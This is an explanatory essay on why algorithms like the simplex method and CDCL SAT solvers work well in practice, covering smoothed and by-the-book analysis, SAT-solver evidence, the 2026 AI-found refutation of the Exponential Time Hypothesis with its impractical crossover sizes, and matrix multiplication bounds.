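Bach and Huiberts also proved that the exponent of σ is optimal. They constructed programs for which every simplex method needs at least about σ^-1/2·d^1/2 pivots after the noise, leaving out a logarithmic factor. The constraints are spread so evenly in all directions that the feasible region is almost a ball, with very short edges. This takes about (4/σ)^d constraints, or about 10^260 for d = 100 and σ = 0.01, so the lower bound has no bearing on programs that anyone could store.

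### What kind of explanation this is

Huiberts and colleagues estimate that the simplex method typically takes about d + n pivots in practice, or 1,100 in this example. Even with its constant factor left out, the latest bound is nearly 100,000 times too high, so it is no use for predicting running time.

The theorem rules out any neighborhood of inputs, wide compared with σ, in which the shadow vertex method is usually exponentially slow. This holds around every linear program, including those built on the polytopes that refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026. The result helps explain why users haven't run into a Klee-Minty cube in more than 70 years. But it only concerns the type of growth, and the evidence that actual pivot counts are low still comes from running the software.

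Smoothed analysis was also developed after people already knew that the simplex method was fast. Spielman says in the interview that he wanted a theoretical explanation for algorithms that are "never observed to fail," and he and Teng looked for a model that would give the right answer for a known case. This is a legitimate way to find an explanation, but the model's success on that case is then weak evidence that it is correct. A new prediction that turned out to be true would be better evidence.

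### Zeros, precision and the meaning of σ

Bach and colleagues argue that the noise in smoothed analysis does not correspond to anything in real linear programs. Most real programs are sparse, with fewer than 0.1 percent of their coefficients nonzero. A program with 10,000 variables and 10,000 constraints has 100 million coefficients, of which fewer than 100,000 would be nonzero. Gaussian noise makes all 100 million nonzero. In the bakery example, cake has a coefficient of zero in the flour limit x ≤ 6, but the noise would make cake use a little of the bread's flour.

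Spielman and Teng recognized this problem and suggested adding noise only to the nonzero coefficients. Bach and colleagues show that this does not work for Bland's rule. The rule is slow on the Klee-Minty cube for any squashing factor below 1/2, and the factors can differ between constraints. So if the factors start at 1/4 and every nonzero coefficient receives moderate noise, the method still visits exponentially many corners.

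Another common interpretation of σ is measurement error or rounding. Bach and colleagues object that the bound improves as σ grows, which suggests that less precise data should make solvers faster. But solver manuals recommend more precise data, because badly rounded coefficients can slow a solver down.

They also cite a test problem called PILOT4, in which one constraint has coefficients like −15.79081 and −8.598819. Changing each coefficient independently by as little as 0.1 percent makes the original solution violate the constraint by an average of 150 percent of its limit. Although the coefficients look like rough measurements, they probably depend on each other in ways that independent noise destroys.

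Another weakness is that the proof covers the shadow vertex pivot rule, which solvers rarely use. Most use versions of the steepest-edge rule, which chooses the edge along which the objective improves fastest per unit of distance. Spielman and Teng thought it reasonable to expect that the simplex method would also usually take polynomial time under other rules. Nobody has proved this for steepest edge, partly because the only known way to describe the path it takes is to follow it pivot by pivot.

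The theorem is still true, but these objections weaken the claim that it explains how the simplex method behaves in a solver. The interpretation they weaken least is that slow inputs are isolated, but even there the evidence is about dense problems close to a sparse one.

### Analysis "by the book"

Bach and colleagues propose a different procedure, which they call by-the-book analysis. The researcher first studies how people implement an algorithm and what inputs they give it, then writes assumptions based on those observations, and finally proves a bound. For the simplex method, they combined textbooks on implementation with the source code, manuals and interviews already described, and three features stood out.

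- **Tolerances.** Solvers need them because they store numbers to about 16 decimal digits and can lose around 10 of those when they solve the equations for a corner. The default is 10^-6 in Glop, Gurobi and MOSEK and 10^-7 in HiGHS.
- **Scaling.** Manuals ask users to choose units that keep the numbers moderate. Gurobi's recommends limits of at most 10^4 and nonzero coefficients between 10^-3 and 10^6.
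- **Perturbations.** Solvers perturb objectives as well as limits, and the developers of Gurobi and MOSEK confirmed that the initial perturbations are proportional to the tolerance.

Smoothed analysis assumes the input already contains noise when the solver receives it. Spielman points out that adding noise to a bad input is not a way to solve it faster, because the noise can change the answer a lot. In the by-the-book model, the solver itself adds noise, but only to the constraints' limits and within an error the user has agreed to accept. It leaves the coefficients unchanged, including the zeros.

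The theorem bounds the expected number of pivots by

O( d^1.5 · ln(n) · √( (M/f) · ln( d·κ·N·ln(n) / (f·p) ) ) ).

Here f is the tolerance for violating a limit, and p is the corresponding tolerance for the objective. M is the mean width of the feasible region, its extent averaged over all directions. N is an upper bound on how much the objective can vary, and κ measures how strongly the equations for a corner can magnify errors. N and κ appear only inside the logarithm, so even very large values have little effect.

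The proof uses the random changes to show that the method usually makes substantial progress. A typical corner on the route is unlikely to lie very close to a constraint it doesn't touch, because a random shift in the constraints rarely leaves it there. A random starting objective gives a similar guarantee about the directions in which each corner is best. Two consecutive corners with both properties must be a reasonable distance apart, and the total distance is limited, so the number of such steps is limited too.

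### How the assumptions were checked

The assumption about mean width most needed evidence. Bach and colleagues estimated the mean width of feasible regions from two standard collections of test problems by measuring each region in 100 random directions. In MIPLIB 2017, after they dropped the requirement that some variables be whole numbers, 111 regions had a mean width below 100 and 12 were above 10,000. In the older NETLIB collection, 18 of the 58 regions they could measure were above 10,000. They suspect that the wide regions belong to badly scaled problems but have not tested this. They also measured the problems as users had submitted them, before the automatic rescaling that solvers perform.

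They suggest M ≤ 1,000, N < 10^9 and tolerances of 10^-6 as reasonable values. With these values, d = 100 and n = 1,000, the bound for the main phase of the method (after it has found a starting corner) is about 2 billion pivots without the leading constant and about 600 billion with the published constant of 316. The larger figure is higher than the latest smoothed bound at σ = 0.01 and hundreds of millions of times the count seen in practice.

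The improvement is in the assumptions, which can be checked against a solver's manual or measured on a problem. These assumptions also make the theory easier to prove wrong. Taken literally, the bound suggests that making the tolerance 100 times smaller could multiply the number of pivots by 10, but Bach and colleagues know of no reports of so large an effect. They think the discrepancy arises because their proof ignores most of the region's geometry.

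Some evidence supports one prediction the proof implies, that parts of the shadow's outline with many corners should also be strongly curved when the projection plane is random. In 1998, long before the theory existed, Stefan Fischer made drawings of a NETLIB problem called scagr25 that show this pattern for a random plane but not for a fixed one. This evidence comes from a single problem.

The model still differs from real solvers in several ways. It uses exact arithmetic and a shadow vertex rule, so the objection about pivot rules applies here too. It perturbs the limits once at the start, whereas solvers can add and remove perturbations as they go, and HiGHS initially perturbs the objective. Bach and colleagues also departed from their own procedure by replacing the region's diameter with its mean width after starting on the proof, because the mean width gave a better bound and was easier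 to measure. No one has tested whether problems with a large mean width take more pivots.

### Smoothed analysis of k-means

Researchers have applied smoothed analysis to many other algorithms, including k-means, which sorts data points into k groups. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. This can take exponentially many rounds on specially constructed data, but in practice it usually stops much sooner. A 2011 smoothed analysis, cited by Bach and Huiberts, bounds the expected number of rounds by a polynomial in the number of points and 1/σ.

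The noise is easier to justify in clustering than in linear programming, because the points are often physical measurements with separate errors, and shifting each one slightly usually leaves the groups much as they were. Anyone who wants to use the theorem can estimate the noise level σ from the accuracy of the measuring instrument.

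## SAT solvers: an NP-complete problem often solved in practice

Smoothed analysis suits numerical inputs, because noise can shift a number slightly. A logical formula can't be shifted slightly in the same way, since deleting a single "not" can turn a formula with many solutions into one with none. Theorists therefore need a different explanation for the success of SAT solvers, programs that try to make a formula true by choosing true or false for each variable. Theory also gave less reason to expect success than it did for linear programming, because SAT is NP-complete.

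### Writing a problem as a formula

SAT solvers normally take a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause joins variables or their negations (written ¬) with "or" (written ∨). A solution must make every clause true.

Suppose a user is choosing which of six software packages, A to F, to install. The variable a is true if the user installs package A, and likewise for the others.

| Clause | Formula | Meaning |
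|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ∨ b | The user wants A or B |
| 2 | ¬c ∨ ¬d | C and D clash |
| 3 | d ∨ e | The user wants D or E |
| 4 | ¬a ∨ ¬e ∨ f | A and E together require F |
| 5 | ¬e ∨ ¬f | E and F clash |

Six variables have only 64 combinations of values, so a computer could try them all. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90.

Circuits translate into clauses just as directly. An AND gate with inputs x and y and output z becomes the clauses ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z, x ∨ ¬z and y ∨ ¬z. In bounded model checking, engineers make K copies of a circuit's clauses, one for each clock step, and add the condition that a certain bug occurs. A solution is a sequence of inputs that triggers the bug. If there is no solution, the bug cannot occur within K steps.

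*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) also lists planning, software verification and open problems in mathematics among the uses of SAT solvers. The solvers' proof for one of those mathematical problems, the Pythagorean triples problem, takes up about 200 terabytes.

### Running CDCL by hand

In the 1990s, most solvers that could prove a formula unsolvable used DPLL, a backtracking method named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses a value for one variable at a time and reverses the latest guess when something goes wrong. Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, adds a way of recording why a guess failed. The solvers GRASP (1996) and Chaff (2001) established it, and most modern solvers still use it. It repeats these steps:

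1. **Propagation.** If all entries of a clause but one are false, make the last one true. Continue until no clause forces anything.
2. **Decision.** If no clause is false, guess a value for some unassigned variable. Each guess opens a new level.
3. **Conflict.** If every entry of some clause is false, find a combination of values that caused this, add a clause that forbids it, and jump back to an earlier level.

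On the package formula, a run might start like this.

| Level | Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision | a = true | Guess |
| 2 | Decision | b = true | Guess |
| 3 | Decision | c = true | Guess |
| 3 | Propagation | d = false | Clause 2 |
| 3 | Propagation | e = true | Clause 3 |
| 3 | Propagation | f = true | Clause 4 |
| 3 | Conflict | Clause 5 is false | e and f are both true |

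To find the cause, the solver combines the false clause, ¬e ∨ ¬f, with the clause that forced f to be true, ¬a ∨ ¬e ∨ f. Since f cannot be both true and false, the two clauses imply ¬a ∨ ¬e. This learned clause means that A and E can never go together, whatever happens to C.

The solver now backjumps to level 1, where a is true, because that is the earliest level at which the learned clause forces a value. It drops the guess about B, because B had nothing to do with the conflict. The learned clause makes e false, clause 3 makes d true, and clause 2 makes c false. Setting b and f to false completes a solution, which is to install A and D.

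DPLL would only have reversed the guess about C. It could then have tried E again and run into the same conflict. On a large formula, this could happen many times in different parts of the search.

CDCL leaves several choices open, and solvers make them using heuristics. A common one is to first guess values for variables that appeared in recent conflicts. Solvers also restart often, dropping all guesses but keeping learned clauses, and they delete learned clauses that seem unlikely to help.

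### How much solvers can do

Early formulas from bounded model checking had tens of thousands of variables, and conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) solved them up to 100 times faster than any other approach. In 2014, Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, wrote that solvers routinely handled industrial formulas with millions of variables.

Researchers also hold regular solver competitions. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 solvers running on a single processor core each attempted 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The winner solved 327, or 82 percent. If a solver reported that a formula had no solution, it got credit only if a separate program could verify its proof.

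Solvers still fail on many formulas. *SAT-ACT* (2026) tested two versions of the solver CaDiCaL on the 1,200 main-track formulas from 2023 to 2025, and 411 of them were solved by neither. Since the organizers seek hard formulas, these figures probably understate how often solvers succeed in ordinary use.

More computing power doesn't necessarily help much with the remaining formulas. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a research group's account of that year's competition, reports that the group's solver Mallob solved 300 formulas with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds per formula. The second setup allowed five times as much total processor time, although some of that is wasted when so many cores work on one formula.

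Faster computers might still account for much of the progress over the decades. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested this by running old and new solvers on old and new computers, using 200 formulas with a limit of 900 seconds each. The table gives the range for three solvers in each group.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 37–73 solved | 71–93 solved |
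| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 77–106 solved | 188–195 solved |

New solvers on the 1999 computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. But the two groups tie at 124 formulas if we count every formula that at least one solver in the group solved. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* later cited this experiment as evidence that algorithmic progress "dominates", a stronger claim than these numbers support. The formulas also had to be small enough for the 1999 computer, and some of the new solvers were probably at a disadvantage on it because their developers had tuned them for modern hardware.

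The experiment included two solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in the same style, one using DPLL and the other CDCL. On the 2019 computer, with the same preprocessing, the DPLL solver solved 45 formulas and the CDCL solver solved 104. Faster hardware would help little if each added variable doubled the running time, because a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

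### Pigeons, holes and resolution proofs

The step that produced the learned clause is an example of resolution, which takes one clause containing x and another containing ¬x and derives a clause with all their other entries. When a CDCL solver finds that a formula has no solution, it has derived the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. The steps of that derivation form a resolution refutation. The solver has to carry out those steps, so if every refutation of a formula is long, every CDCL run on it is long too.

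In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution refutation of the pigeonhole formulas grows exponentially with the number of holes, n. These formulas encode the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. The variable p(i, j) is true if pigeon i is in hole j. One clause per pigeon puts it in some hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons keeps them from sharing it. For 20 holes, the formula has 420 variables and 4,221 clauses, which is tiny by industrial standards.

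People can count the pigeons and see at once that they don't fit. Resolution has no rule for counting, and it cannot use the fact that all pigeons are interchangeable. Lipton (2009), *SAT Solvers*, a blog post written with much help from the complexity theorist Paul Beame, identifies this kind of symmetry as one reason solvers fail.

The theorem covers plain CDCL, but developers can add other techniques to a solver. A symmetry-breaking tool adds clauses that rule out all but one of several equivalent arrangements. In the pigeonhole problem, it could add "pigeon 1 is in hole 1", since the holes are interchangeable. Resolution has no such "without loss of generality" step. The winner of the 2026 main track combined a symmetry-breaking tool, Satsuma, with the CDCL solver Kissat. Like the zeros-and-ones sorting program, this combination avoids a lower bound because it does not meet one of the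 bound's conditions.

The correspondence also works in the other direction, but less usefully. If a formula has a short resolution refutation, CDCL with restarts can find one of similar length, provided that it always guesses the right variable. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) point out in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that finding a short refutation is NP-hard even when one exists. The existence of a short refutation therefore doesn't guarantee that a real CDCL solver will find one quickly, though a lower bound on refutation length still applies to every such solver.

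### Random formulas at the threshold

Random 3-SAT formulas are also hard at small sizes. To make one, researchers draw three variables at random for each clause and negate each with probability one half. Almost every formula has a solution when there are few clauses per variable, and almost none does when there are many. The switch happens at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and running times peak near that ratio.

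Mu and Hoos (2015), in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, measured how solving time grows with the number of variables at this threshold. The DPLL-based solver kcnfs had a median time of 0.04 seconds for 200 variables and 27.6 seconds for 400. They fitted an exponential and a polynomial curve to the times up to 400 variables, then tested both curves on larger formulas. For 550 variables, the exponential curve predicted between 2,622 and 4,902 seconds and the polynomial curve between 972 and 1,402. The measured median was 3,896 seconds.

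The exponential curve is roughly proportional to 1.033^n, so the running time doubles about every 21 variables. Extrapolated to 1,000 variables, it gives about 270 years. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) reports that even Kissat, a CDCL solver that won the main tracks in 2024, struggles with the hardest random formulas at sizes far below those of practical problems.

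WalkSAT, a different method, does much better on the threshold formulas that have solutions. It starts with random values and repeatedly changes a variable in some false clause. Its median time was 0.385 seconds for 1,000 variables and grew roughly like n^3.2 in these tests. But it can't prove that a formula has no solution, and measurements up to a few thousand variables don't establish that growth stays polynomial.

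NP-completeness had not predicted that random formulas would be hard. Researchers located the hard ones by experiment.

### What makes industrial formulas easy?

The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have some hidden structure that solvers exploit. A good measure of structure should separate easy formulas from hard ones of similar origin. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested this in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (2026) on 766 circuit-checking problems from a hardware verification benchmark. They wrote each one out for every number of clock steps from 1 to 100, which gave 76,600 formulas, and timed a simplified version of CaDiCaL on them.

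| Best-fitting growth of solving time | Problems |
|---|---|
| Linear | 333 |
| Polynomial, but more than linear | 268 |
| Exponential | 148 |
| Unclassified | 17 |

So exponential growth also occurs in industrial formulas, for about one problem in five. Competition results don't show this, because they count solved formulas of unrelated sizes.

A backdoor is a set of variables in a formula that, once given suitable values, leaves a remainder that simple rules can solve. If a million-variable formula had a backdoor of 20 variables, a solver given that backdoor would need to try at most 2^20, or about a million, combinations of values. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) compared backdoor size and other measures with the logarithm of solving time, using the winner of the 2016 competition and nearly 7,000 industrial and crafted formulas. Each measure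 correlated only weakly with solving time, although some combinations of measures correlated much more strongly. Singh and colleagues report that industrial formulas often have large backdoors. Even a small backdoor helps only if the solver finds it, and the 2017 study allowed 24 hours per formula to compute one but 5,000 seconds to solve the formula.

**Treewidth.** A formula can be drawn as a network with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. Treewidth measures how far this network is from a tree. Given a suitable way to split up the network, an algorithm can solve the formula in time that is linear in its length but exponential in the treewidth. That guarantee is for a different algorithm from CDCL, and CDCL solves many industrial formulas even though they often have large treewidth. The circuit problems are not evidence that treewidth explains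 CDCL's speed either. Each is a chain of similar copies, so a treewidth-based algorithm's time would grow linearly with the number of clock steps on all 766, but CDCL's time grew exponentially on 148 of them.

**Community structure.** In many industrial formulas, the variables form clusters, or communities, with many connections inside and few between them. Several studies found that modularity, a measure of this clustering, correlates with solving time. A refined version that accounts for clusters within clusters correlates more closely. But Zhang and colleagues found high modularity in both the linear and exponential problems. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) analyzed CDCL's average performance on formulas with communities and concluded that this structure alone may not explain CDCL's success.

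Ciphers are another example of structured problems that seem hard for SAT solvers. Lipton notes that the encryption standard AES has a very orderly circuit, yet no solver is known to break it.

### Vardi's complaint

In a 2014 letter following a workshop for SAT theorists and engineers, Vardi wrote that worst-case analysis "sheds very little light" on how algorithms behave on real formulas. Theorists had proved that current solvers need exponential time on certain formulas, but this didn't worry practitioners, who kept using them. Vardi also criticized the engineers' approach of inventing heuristics and testing them on benchmarks, because nobody understood why the successful ones worked or why solvers did badly in some areas.

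Solvers have continued to improve without such understanding. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, an AI system that repeatedly improved solver code using only solvers and formulas from the 2024 competition. Its best solvers then beat the human-designed winners on the 2025 formulas. This is good evidence that the improvements carry over to new formulas, but it doesn't explain why they work.

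Some later research addresses Vardi's question. The thesis *Understanding and Enhancing CDCL-based SAT Solvers* found that solvers tend to work on one region of a formula at a time, and that the choice of heuristic strongly affects how local the search is. Singh and colleagues formalized a similar idea in a theorem about what they call proofdoors.

Suppose a formula with no solution splits into a chain of chunks, such as a circuit's successive clock steps. After working through the first few chunks, a solver needs to remember only what they imply about the variables they share with the rest. That summary is an interpolant, and a proofdoor is a sequence of them, one at each boundary between chunks. For a formula with n variables and k chunks, the theorem gives a resolution refutation of size

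O( n · 3^(w+s) · k · c ).

Here c is the largest number of clauses in any summary, and w measures how far a chunk is from having a simple linear layout. The number s limits how many clauses of one summary the solver needs to derive a clause of the next. If c and k grow at most linearly in n, and w and s grow at most logarithmically, the whole expression is polynomial. Singh and colleagues proved that these conditions hold for formulas that check whether floating-point addition gives the same result in either order, although the overall width of these formulas is large.

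Zhang, Vardi and colleagues looked for proofdoors in actual solver runs. On the linear problems, the solver usually built up small summaries in order, chunk by chunk. On the exponential problems, the summaries they sampled grew exponentially, and the solver typically did not build them up in order. When they scrambled the linear formulas, which changed the solver's initial variable order but not the underlying problem, the summaries got larger and the solver slowed down. This is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated formulas, because it compares each formula with a scrambled version of itself.

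Proofdoors are still a partial answer. The experiments cover one kind of industrial formula and a solver with several standard features turned off, and the theorem applies to an ideal solver that guesses well. Cutting a formula into chunks poorly can make the summaries exponentially large, even if another way of cutting it keeps them small. Deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given size is NP-hard, so the theory offers no general, quick way to tell in advance whether a formula will be easy.

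### What NP-completeness entitled anyone to predict

Assuming P ≠ NP, it was reasonable to predict that every solver would fail on some formulas, and every solver has. The pigeonhole theorem establishes this for plain CDCL without any hardness assumption. Better theory has not produced a practical replacement either. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis will never beat CDCL.

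NP-completeness alone did not justify predicting that a chip designer's formulas would be hard. That prediction also required assuming that ordinary formulas resemble the worst ones, which people could test only by running solvers. Writing a circuit check as a SAT formula shows that SAT is at least as hard as the check, but the check itself could be much easier, and some checks may have fast special-purpose algorithms that nobody has looked for. The completeness proof was also useful in practice. It showed that every problem in NP can be translated into SAT, so one good solver can serve many fields.

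It is also unsafe to infer from solvers' industrial success that SAT is easy in practice. Lipton suggests that some formulas are easy through a kind of natural selection, since an engineer may revise a design until the solver can check it. A solver's record on such designs is weaker evidence of how it will perform on designs that nobody has adapted to it. In a comment on Lipton's post, Beame adds that correct systems are often easy to verify, while the ones that give solvers trouble tend to contain bugs.

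## Algorithms that win only at sizes no computer can hold

Even if P ≠ NP, a SAT algorithm could be far faster than trying every combination of values. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps for n variables would need only about a million steps for n = 400. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized that no SAT algorithm is this fast. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, but their algorithms would not solve any real formula sooner. The asymptotically fastest matrix multiplication algorithms also save no time on real inputs.

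### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is SAT for formulas with at most three literals per clause. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The strong version (SETH) is that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT, which allows up to k literals per clause, in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If SETH is true, algorithms can improve less and less on the 2^n steps of exhaustive search as clauses get longer.

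ETH and SETH are both stronger than P ≠ NP, and theorists used them as assumptions in proving problems hard because they imply specific running times. Lance Fortnow gives examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). If ETH is true, finding k points that are all connected to each other in a network of n points takes time n to a power proportional to k, so trying every group of k points is close to optimal. If SETH is true, searching n lists of zeros and ones for two that never have a 1 in the same place takes about n² steps, as many as comparing every pair.

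In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow acknowledged that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like SETH. But he thought they were unlikely to be disproved soon, so he took them as evidence of the "extreme hardness" of certain problems, such as computing the edit distance between two texts (the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one into the other) in much less than quadratic time.

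Even if the exponential time hypothesis is true, it doesn't predict the running time for any particular formula, because it doesn't give the value of c in its lower bound of 2^(cn) steps for n variables. With c = 0.00001, a formula with a million variables might need only 2^10, or 1,024, steps.

### How the refutations work

An internal Claude model found the core algorithm of Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on October 16, with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. Both algorithms count a formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether it has one, and both companies formalized a subexponential bound in Lean. Apart from polynomial factors, the running time is

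2^( C · n · log log n / √(log n) ),

where C is a hidden constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c > 0. This refutes ETH. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses a small example to explain the method in the main part of OpenAI's paper. The clauses x1 ∨ x2 and x2 ∨ x3 have five solutions. One can count them by giving each clause a score of 1 if true and 0 if false, multiplying the two scores, and adding the products for all eight combinations of values. The two clauses can't be counted separately because they share x2.

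We now replace x2 in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)·x2 + T·x3, and the total becomes 5 − 2T. Setting T = 0 gives the original problem. At T = 1, the second clause contains only x3, so the problem splits into two independent parts with three solutions and one solution, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Because the total is linear in T, its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 determine the answer at T = 0, which is 5.

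In a large formula, the total is a polynomial of higher degree in T, so the algorithm needs its value and several rates of change at more than one T. The groups of variables also affect one another through summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the algorithm goes through every combination of summary values. Smaller groups are quicker to count but need more summaries. OpenAI's proof balances the two kinds of work so that the total work stays below 2^n for large n, by a margin that grows very slowly.

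### Where the new algorithms start to win

The table shows the exponent as a multiple of n, using logarithms to base 2 and assuming C = 1.

| Variables | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05n |
| 65,536 | 1.00n |
| 1 million | 0.97n |
| 2^100 | 0.66n |
| 2^1000 | 0.32n |
| 2^131071 | 0.05n |

Exhaustive search has exponent n, so the formula is no improvement until 65,536 variables. Older 3-SAT algorithms that don't use randomness already have an exponent of about 0.41n. The formula only reaches that at about 2^471 variables, far more than the roughly 10^80 (2^266) atoms in the observable universe.

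With a larger constant C, the bound needs far more variables to beat exhaustive search. Using natural logarithms, as OpenAI does, Dias and Lima calculate that it needs more than 10^32 variables if C = 2 and more than 10^126 if C = 3. They also trace the constants through the proof of OpenAI's best bound. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, that proof guarantees a speedup only when the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

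According to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the algorithm behind the best bound runs an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a threshold with 39,457 decimal digits. Like the polytopes of dimension 10^(10^19) that refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a formula of this size is far too large to store. Even if someone could store it, 2^(0.05n) steps would take too long to run.

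Anthropic's algorithm has thresholds of the same kind. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) compares it with the best earlier algorithms, which is a harder test than comparing it with exhaustive search.

| Algorithm | Formulas | Compared with | Crossover size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | All | Exhaustive search | At least 2^(10^10) variables | Szeider |
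| OpenAI, appendix | All | Exhaustive search | At least 2^131071 variables and clauses | Szeider |
| Anthropic | 5 clauses per variable | Exhaustive search | 2^275616 clauses | Szeider |
| Anthropic | 1 clause per variable | Best earlier algorithms | 2^33858 clauses | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic | All 3-SAT | Best earlier algorithms | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables | Majdoddin |

The sizes are so large because the savings accumulate slowly. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of nodes that share bits, which it handles in levels. Each extra level divides the exponent by only about 1.4, the square root of 2, but squares the number of nodes the network must have. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels and raises the required number of nodes to the fourth power.

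According to Majdoddin, both companies say in their papers that the algorithms are not meant to be run. The theorem is correct, but expecting faster SAT solvers from it required assuming that real formulas are larger than the crossover size. Within days, researchers published calculations that disproved this assumption.

### What happens to results that assumed ETH

A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, then problem X needs this much time" is still valid after the refutation, but it no longer supports its conclusion about X, which may still be true. Fortnow points out that the new algorithms bring nothing new for problems such as the traveling salesman problem, because translating such problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

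Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds relied on ETH. They propose basing many of them on an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It holds that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because dividing the exponent n by roughly √(log n) reduces it less, for large enough n, than lowering it to even n^0.99.

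The repaired bounds are a little weaker. For finding a route that visits every point of a planar network once, ETH excluded any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis still excludes exponents such as n^0.49, but its bounds don't capture logarithmic factors. This affects the problem of choosing one point from each of k rows of k points so that all chosen points are connected. ETH implied that trying all k^k choices was essentially optimal, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis does not imply this. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) reports that Szeider suggests keeping this lower bound as a separate hypothesis.

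These repairs replace one unproved assumption with another, which could also fail. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted another assumption behind many lower bounds, and known translations between problems immediately gave faster algorithms for several of them. Lower bounds that need no hardness assumption would avoid this risk, but they are very hard to prove. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that for circuits, a standard model of computation, nobody has even proved that some problem in NP needs more than linear size.

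None of this affects working software. CDCL solvers never used ETH, and programs that compare texts still take quadratic time until someone finds a better method. The refutation could change which problems researchers work on, because SETH is no longer a reason to give up on finding a faster edit distance algorithm.

### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get one entry of the product of two matrices, the standard method multiplies a row of the first by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adds the results. For two matrices that each have n rows and n columns, this takes n³ multiplications, or 8 when n = 2.

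In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. Let the first matrix have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second (e, f) and (g, h). The seven products are

- m1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- m2 = (c + d)e
- m3 = a(f − h)
- m4 = d(g − e)
- m5 = (a + b)h
- m6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- m7 = (b − d)(g + h)

The first row of the answer is m1 + m4 − m5 + m7 and m3 + m5. The second row is m2 + m4 and m1 − m2 + m3 + m6. For example, m3 + m5 = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, which is the correct top-right entry.

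These formulas never change the order of two factors, so each letter can stand for a block of a larger matrix. Strassen's method splits each matrix into four blocks, forms seven block products, and calculates each product the same way. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 7 instead of 8, so the number of operations grows like n^(log2 7), or about n^2.81. For n = 1,024, Strassen's method uses 282 million multiplications, while the standard method uses 1.07 billion.

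Each level also needs 18 additions or subtractions of blocks. If the method splits all the way down to single numbers, it uses about 7·n^2.81 operations, compared with about 2n³ for the standard method, so it does more work at n = 512 but less at n = 1,024. Splitting only once and using the standard method for the seven block products saves operations from n = 16.

Measured crossover sizes are higher than 16 because processors don't run all operations equally fast and programmers have tuned the standard method for decades. Strassen's method could be faster from around 100 rows on older computers, but on newer ones the crossover is more often between 500 and a few thousand rows, and the gain just above it is small. People do multiply matrices this large, so Strassen's method is practical for some large matrices.

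### From 2.81 to exactly 9/4

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that the running time for multiplying two n × n matrices can approach. It is at least 2, since the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Over five decades, theorists lowered the upper bound from Strassen's 2.81 to about 2.371.

On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is at most 9/4, but the proof did not construct an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's mathematical results, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit algorithm.

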